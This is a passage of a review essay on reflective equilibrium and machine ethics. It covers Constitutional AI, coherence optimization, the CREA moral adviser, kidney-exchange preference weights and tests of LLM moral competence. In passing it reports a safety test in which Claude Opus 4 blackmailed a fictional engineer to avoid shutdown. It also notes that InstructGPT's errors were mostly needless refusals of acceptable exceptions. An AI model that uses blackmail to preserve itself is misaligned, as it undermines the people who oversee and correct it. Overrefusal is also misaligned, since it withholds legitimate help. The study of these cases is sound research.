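An older objection is that reflective equilibrium merely presents people's prejudices as principles. The philosopher Richard Brandt called the method "no more than a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Beisbart and Brun (2024), in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, reply that no method of justification can turn arbitrary input into truth, and that this one gives people more reason to revise bad judgments than critics allow. Judgments must fit one another, fit a systematic theory and, in the wide form of the method, agree with background theories. For example, people who commit the gambler's fallacy may have a rule that fits all their guesses about coin tosses, but probability theory gives them a reason to abandon both the rule and the guesses. Some bad input may also never lead to an equilibrium, in which case the method justifies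 nothing.

How much this reply helps depends on the background theories. In another case from the 2021 paper, the reasoner starts with s3, s4 and s5, all of which follow from s1. The procedure keeps all three, adopts s1 as her principle and commits her to its other consequences. If the three judgments expressed a consistent prejudice against disabled patients, she would end up with a general principle of discrimination against them and apply it to new cases. Mutual adjustment removes inconsistent prejudices far more reliably than consistent ones. CRE lacks background theories, so its users would have to add some before relying on this reply.

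Critics also object that a method with several possible end points cannot justify any of them. Beisbart and Brun answer that, on almost any account of justification, people with different evidence or aims can be justified in holding different views. Learning that someone else has reached a different equilibrium is a reason to re-examine one's own. Even people with the same starting point may face ties, or lack the time to explore every order of revision. Physicists are in a similar position with rival accounts of quantum measurement, each better by some standards and worse by others.

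This is a good defense of the method as an account of what individuals may reasonably believe, but it is less useful to the designers of a kidney-matching program. Two ethicists can each be justified in ranking patients differently, while the program has to apply a single ranking. Its designers would need another way to choose, such as a vote, and the result's authority would then come partly from the vote.

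Beisbart and Brun concede that people with limited time and memory may never reach a full equilibrium, and treat it as an ideal to approach by degrees. That view suits the engineering project better, since a team can show that a new version of its program fits its principles and test cases better than the last one, without claiming to have reached full equilibrium.

### Constitutions for language models

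Language models remove one practical obstacle because they can work with ordinary sentences, so nobody has to list every implication in advance. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, argues that developers who train these models already follow something like reflective equilibrium. The closest parallel is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. Developers write a list of principles, called a constitution. A model uses these principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers, then trains on the revisions. Further training uses AI feedback based on the constitution.

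Brophy compares the raw training text to a person's unfiltered moral reactions, human ratings of answers to considered judgments, the trained model's habits of response to principles, and the constitution to background theories. The match is loose, partly because he also lists the constitution's rules among the principles, and a rule cannot independently support itself. Brophy acknowledges that the developers, not the model, do the reflecting and that a model's outputs are not beliefs.

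Brophy's main complaint, that constitutions are "fixed" and so cannot be revised when they conflict with a judgment about a case, is too sweeping. Developers can change a constitution between training one model and the next, and Brophy himself cites a 2023 Anthropic project that drafted one with public input. Later in the paper he says only that principles "may" be fixed. His criticism does hold within training, which uses the constitution to correct the model's answers but has no step for revising the constitution in light of those answers. Any revision depends on developers deciding to make one.

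To close that gap, Brophy proposes a score for how well a model's moral judgments agree with its constitution and with ethical theories. Persistent disagreement would trigger a human-supervised review of the constitution. He has not tested the idea. His leading example is a 2025 safety test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. The example gives his proposal little support, because the model had departed from a sound principle and the remedy was better training, not a different constitution.

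### Coherence without an answer key

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of how a language model can improve its answers without anyone marking them. They present reflective equilibrium as a philosophical description of where such a process might end. Their method takes a set of questions and looks for the combination of answers that the model finds most probable as a whole. The coherence of answers a₁ to aₙ is the sum of their log probabilities, each calculated given the answers before it:

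coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

In their example, a model gives a probability of 0.3 to someone using mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and 0.175 to mustard on burgers with ketchup on fries. Mayonnaise on both therefore has the higher coherence score, at −1.74 against −2.51. Yet when each food is considered separately, mustard is the more likely choice for burgers and ketchup for fries, at 0.35 each against 0.3 for mayonnaise. Answers can score higher together because they fit with each other, as judgments gain support from fitting together in reflective equilibrium.

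Checking every combination of answers is again impossible for long lists of questions. The researchers use Gibbs sampling, which picks one question at random, draws a new answer to it given the current answers to the others, and repeats. Each step takes little computation, and in the long run the process favors coherent combinations, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one quickly.

They tested a version of this on school mathematics problems with a small, one-billion-parameter model. In the best setting, accuracy rose over 40 rounds from 24.9% to 35.6% on the questions the model was working through, and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate questions. In preliminary runs the process sometimes collapsed, which the researchers attribute to its settling too early on answers that were coherent but wrong. Another test used honest solutions to hard mathematics problems alongside solutions written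 to be wrong but convincing. A very small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it rated them one by one, but the honest ones scored higher on a measure of how well solutions to related problems fitted together.

The model made these gains without being given any correct answers during the process. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to its earlier training on human text. They prove that, under certain assumptions, a method that favors easily compressed sets of answers has the highest guaranteed minimum accuracy when it starts from the closest available approximation to the source of the correct answers. They caution that a better guarantee may not lead to better results in practice.

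Anyone can check mathematical results against an answer key. A model's predictions about moral answers come from what people have written, including their shared prejudices, so the most coherent set of answers may just be the one that best fits those writings. Coherence optimization is therefore a promising way to find inconsistent moral judgments, but the objection about bias applies to it as much as to the older versions.

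### A moral adviser that grades itself

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, went furthest toward a working system. Their program, CREA, takes a moral dilemma from a user and works through it in up to twenty steps. It forms a first judgment and compares it with relevant ethical principles. If they agree, the program goes almost directly to its final checks. If they conflict and adjustment seems possible, it explores alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each. It adopts a judgment if the score for it exceeds the score against it by at least 30 points, and otherwise adjusts again. The program advises the user, who makes the decision.

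The researchers compared four configurations. In the first, a single language model carried out the whole procedure. The second divided the work among specialized agents running on one model. The third had five models from different companies contribute at certain steps. The fourth added a library of ethical principles and an archive of CREA's earlier deliberations. Each configuration ran 500 times, with each of the five models leading five runs on each of 20 dilemmas.

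The same five models then scored the advice, mostly on five-point scales. The fullest version scored higher than the single model by 0.12 points for consistency, 0.21 for how well it justified its advice and 0.13 for agreement with ethical principles. It scored 0.47 lower for following the procedure properly. The overall averages did not differ significantly. The lower procedure score is hard to interpret because the scoring models saw all of the single model's steps together but judged the other configurations one step at a time. The archive could also return earlier runs of the same dilemma, so some of its benefit may have come from CREA reusing its own answers.

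Kim and Ahn say that their comparison measures differences between designs as judged by language models, not whether the advice is morally right. Models trained on similar text may miss the same problems, so their agreement is weak evidence of quality. An earlier study tested the same twenty-step procedure on single models. Language models gave the runs an average of 4.25 out of 5 for following the steps, while five human experts, who assessed 25 runs, gave 3.85. That gap is larger than any gain Kim and Ahn found for the fullest version of CREA over a single model.

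## Modelling people's moral judgments, from kidney allocation to language models

Language models graded CREA's advice, but other researchers started from people's own judgments and tried to turn them into something a machine could use. Kidney allocation became a main test case. Three of the researchers who worked on it, Jana Schaich Borg, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer, also co-wrote the 2022 proposal.

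### From choices to weights

A kidney exchange serves patients whose willing donors have kidneys that don't suit them. Two patients can swap donors if each donor suits the other patient, and longer cycles are possible. Several sets of swaps may tie for the most transplants, as in the 2022 paper's imagined kidney program. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a type-B donor, and two others each have blood type B and a type-A donor. The first can swap with either of the others, and the standard program picks one arbitrarily.

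Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked the public how to break such ties in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020). They had 100 people each name four patient features that a policy should consider and four that it should not. Eighty responses named age as a feature to consider, and ten named it as one to ignore. The counts were 53 and 5 for health that depends on behavior, such as diet or drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health. Dependents came a distant fourth, with 18 and 5, so the researchers kept only the top three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

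The researchers then gave each feature two values, which makes eight types of patient and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people went through all 28 pairs and chose who should get a single kidney. To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each type i a score pᵢ such that

P(i chosen over j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

They set the top score at 1 and fitted the rest to the 8,092 choices.

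| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | One drink a month | No major problems | 1.000 |
| 30 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.103 |
| 70 | One drink a month | No major problems | 0.070 |
| 30 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70 | One drink a month | Skin cancer in remission | 0.024 |
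| 70 | Five drinks a day | No major problems | 0.011 |
| 70 | Five drinks a day | Skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

The model therefore predicts that a person will choose the first type over the second with probability 1 / 1.236, or about 0.81. The scores reflect how often people prefer one patient to another, not how much more they value that patient's life, so this doesn't mean that people think saving the first patient is four times as important.

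The adapted program runs twice. The first run ignores the scores and finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. The second run finds the set of swaps with the highest total score among the sets that help that many patients. Participants had only compared one patient with another, so the researchers thought it wrong to let the scores decide whether, say, two young patients should come before three old ones.

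In 20 simulations of five years each, the standard and adapted programs both matched about 62% of patients. The standard program treated all eight patient types alike, but the adapted one matched the highest-ranked type nearly twice as often as the lowest-ranked. Almost all of the difference was among patients who are hard to match because they have type-O blood or a type-AB donor. For a 70-year-old heavy drinker in that group, a rule that only breaks ties could greatly reduce the chance of a transplant.

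The researchers also replaced the scores with eight almost equal numbers in the same order, from 1 down to 0.993, and the results barely changed. This makes the survey easier to do, since only the order has to be right. But it also means that a bare majority on a close question can count for as much as near-unanimity. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange without involving patients, donors and doctors.

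### Asking the same question twice

Close questions are also the ones people answer least reliably. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose which of two patients should get a kidney, 60 times a day for up to ten days over two weeks, and included the same six pairs of patients every day. The larger of their two studies covers the 52 of 82 recruits who answered at least half of the questions.

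Participants stuck to their usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy repeated pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. In one hard pair, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had an elderly dependent, had waited five years and was underweight. The second would gain twenty years, had no dependents, had waited three years and was obese. Participants chose the first patient 53% of the time overall. If someone makes the same choice 86% of the time, any two of their answers will differ about a quarter of the time. Only five of the 52 participants gave consistent answers on all six pairs.

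People don't seem to change their answers out of carelessness. On that hard pair, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they followed it. They changed their answers more often when the weights estimated for them individually rated the two patients almost equally. This is a problem for anyone fitting a model, because close cases reveal the most about where a person's choice switches from one patient to the other.

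Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each person's answers from each day. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. For an imaginary person who followed a fixed rule perfectly, the models would have agreed on 89%, so the shortage of data explains only part of the disagreement between models of the same person. The gap between 80% and 73% probably understates how much people differ, because the 73% comes from models trained on all of each person's sessions, which are less noisy than models of a single day.

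Some of the instability may be harmless. A person who thinks two patients have equal claims could reasonably pick either, and a good model of her would show no preference. The usual survey can't detect this, because participants have to choose and see each question only once. The samples were small and American, and the participants had nothing at stake, so doctors or patients might answer more consistently. But a team that wants to use public judgments to revise its principles should at least repeat its hardest questions on another day.

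### What the weights leave out

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public as they worked through three pairs of patients, to find out how people reach these choices. One pair was similar to the hard pair above, and 12 of the 20 chose the patient with the dependent.

Many models of such choices give each feature a fixed weight and add up the results. Half of the people interviewed didn't reason this way. One considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, saying that losing a parent is terrible whether there are one or two children. Several thought waiting time mattered only after about five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others gave weight to dependents only if the children, or the patient, were young. Freedman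 and colleagues had avoided the problem by scoring each type of patient as a whole, but that is practical only with a handful of types.

The interviews also showed that people can give a feature the same weight for different reasons. Some saw past drinking as a sign of whether the patient would look after the new kidney, and others held it against the patient as irresponsible. Both views would lower a heavy drinker's score. But if the patient has since completed treatment for alcoholism, the first concern largely disappears, while the second may not. The weight alone doesn't determine how a program should treat that patient.

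In twenty interviews, four people changed their minds while explaining their judgments. One had dismissed working hours as irrelevant, then began to use them as a clue to quality of life after the transplant. Six were unsure of some judgments, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. Reflective equilibrium relies on people revising their judgments, but a survey that records only first answers may miss those revisions. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is, and some participants confused how they had decided with what policy they would recommend.

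Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer so as not to feel guilty, but others feared that loss of feeling.

### When people accept a broken rule

The kidney studies use a list of features fixed in advance. Such a list is harder to make for everyday rules, because people readily accept exceptions that nobody has written down. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) examined exceptions to the rule against cutting in line, using answers from 301 people about 25 scenarios set at a deli, a bathroom or an airport. For example, a customer has dropped his soup spoon and wants a new one, or a traveler's flight leaves in 20 minutes. Participants said whether cutting in was acceptable. They also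 rated how it would affect the person cutting in and the people waiting, and how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same.

Approval varied by degrees across scenarios, so no simple rule, such as letting people cut in if they don't want the line's main service, could account for it. Approval correlated most closely with ratings of what would happen if everyone did the same, which fits the universalization model. But people who already thought cutting in was wrong may have imagined worse results, so the correlation doesn't show which judgment came first.

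Awad and colleagues summarized the findings in a diagram that links the facts of the scenario, a person's estimates of the effects, and the final judgment. An arrow straight from the facts to the judgment represents quick, rule-based thinking, while a path through the estimates represents slower reasoning. Estimates of the harm to others influenced the judgment, but estimates of the benefit to the person cutting in had no detectable effect. Anyone can inspect the diagram and dispute an arrow, but a machine would need to estimate the effects itself to apply the diagram to a new case.

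Language models could supply those estimates. Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, gave models 148 short stories about breaking a rule and compared the models' answers with the majority view of the people surveyed. Some stories were about cutting in line, and others were about a made-up summer-camp ban on jumping into the pool. In others, a stranger asks a man named Hank to damage his neighbor's property. 3% of people thought it was acceptable for Hank to break all the neighbor's windows for $100, but 87% thought he could paint over a mural by the neighbor's daughter if the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son.

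The team's method, MoralCoT, asked InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, a series of questions based on a psychological theory of how people judge exceptions to rules: what the rule is for, whether breaking it in this case would defeat that purpose, and who would gain or lose. The model then gave its judgment. Its F1 score, which penalizes both wrongly allowing and wrongly forbidding exceptions, rose from 54 to 64 out of 100.

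Accuracy rose much less, from 64% to 66%, and a program that always answered no would have scored 61%. The extra questions mainly changed the kind of mistake InstructGPT made. Refusals to allow an exception made up nearly all of its errors without the questions and about two-thirds with them. The questions did not bring the model's probabilities any closer to the share of people who approved, so it missed the gradual variation found in the line-cutting study. It was also little better than chance at telling whether an act fitted the rule's purpose, which is central to the theory. These scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced InstructGPT and many write out intermediate reasoning without special prompting.

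### Why matching people's verdicts is not enough

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, told the university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that many people in recent studies preferred AI models' ethical reasoning to that of humans, including the reasoning in the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. He doesn't think this makes the models moral experts.

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper whose co-authors include May and Sydney Levine, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. A model may have absorbed both the standard dilemmas and the commentary on them during training, so it can reproduce a good answer without working anything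 out. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. A model that has only learned which answers usually go with which stories may fail when a story changes.

InstructGPT had already shown signs of relying on a story's wording. In the stories about a bathroom line, Jin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between how similar two stories were in wording and how similar the model's verdicts were. Across all 148 stories the correlation was only 0.19, so wording can't explain every answer.

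Haas and colleagues propose tests that would be hard to pass by imitation:

- Evaluators would write new cases that look like familiar ones but differ morally. In their example, sperm donation within a family leaves a man both father and half-brother of the same child. A model that condemns it for the usual reasons against incest has matched the wrong pattern.
- They would change one detail at a time. Learning that a husband's lie protects a surprise party should affect the verdict, but learning that he told it on a Tuesday should not.
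- They would ask the same question in different words and formats, because some models have given opposite answers to a question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.
- They would challenge the model's answer, to see whether it abandons a good one under pressure or needs help to reach it.
- They would develop separate tests for different cultures, since moral standards vary and companies sell the same models worldwide.

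The tests of detail depend on an agreed list of morally relevant factors. Nobody disputes that the day of the week is irrelevant, but the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether dependents, obesity and criminal records should count. An evaluator who marks a model down for considering a patient's children has taken a side in that dispute. The consistency tests also need a human comparison, because people change their answers too, mostly in close cases. A model that changes its answer to an easy question because of the format therefore has a different and more serious fault.

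### Recent results

Researchers have begun to test how models reason as well as what they conclude. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, scored models on whether they picked out the morally relevant features of a case, weighed them sensibly and noticed when information was missing. The models generally did better than ordinary people on the kind of short story used in earlier tests, but several did worse than people when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant details. Standard test stories may therefore overstate models' ability, because their writers have already chosen which facts are worth mentioning.

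*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a larger test that Levine also helped supervise, paired 1,000 moral scenarios with more than 23,000 criteria from experts about what good reasoning should include or avoid. A model's results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict its score on the test, so rapid progress in those subjects does not guarantee similar progress in moral reasoning. Written reasoning is only indirect evidence of competence, because a model could learn to mention the right considerations without relying on them.

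*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) recommends checking whether a model's moral judgments meet basic structural conditions before deciding which values it should have, and argues that AI agents based on language models do not yet meet them. This would at least postpone the dispute over whose judgments to use as the standard. But a model with a consistent set of bad values could still pass, just as reflective equilibrium fails to remove consistent prejudices.

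### What language models made easier

Language models removed much of the manual work from the 2022 plan. MedEthEx needed a person to score every duty, and the kidney program could handle only the eight types of patient in its survey. A language model can read a case described in ordinary words and estimate who would be harmed. Researchers can also use one to write hundreds of variations on a story and check a machine's answers to all of them, so the "evaluate" stage takes far less work.

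Language models have contributed less to the plan's scientific goal. Even a model that predicted every survey answer would not show how people reach their answers, because nobody can derive a theory of moral judgment from its billions of parameters. Jin and colleagues' approach is more useful here because their prompts state a psychological theory as a series of steps, so researchers can remove a step and see whether the predictions get worse.

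Language models also do not supply the evidence about people that the plan requires. Richter cites a finding that newer versions of ChatGPT give rather utilitarian answers. A team that used a chatbot instead of a survey might therefore build in a moral theory that the public does not share.

Even a good survey wouldn't settle what to do when the public and experts disagree. Training a model on a written constitution doesn't settle this either, because the developers still choose the principles. In a kidney exchange, a language model could read a patient's full history, including his years of drinking and his recovery, but someone would still have to decide whether the drinking should count against him only as a medical risk, also as a fault, or not at all.
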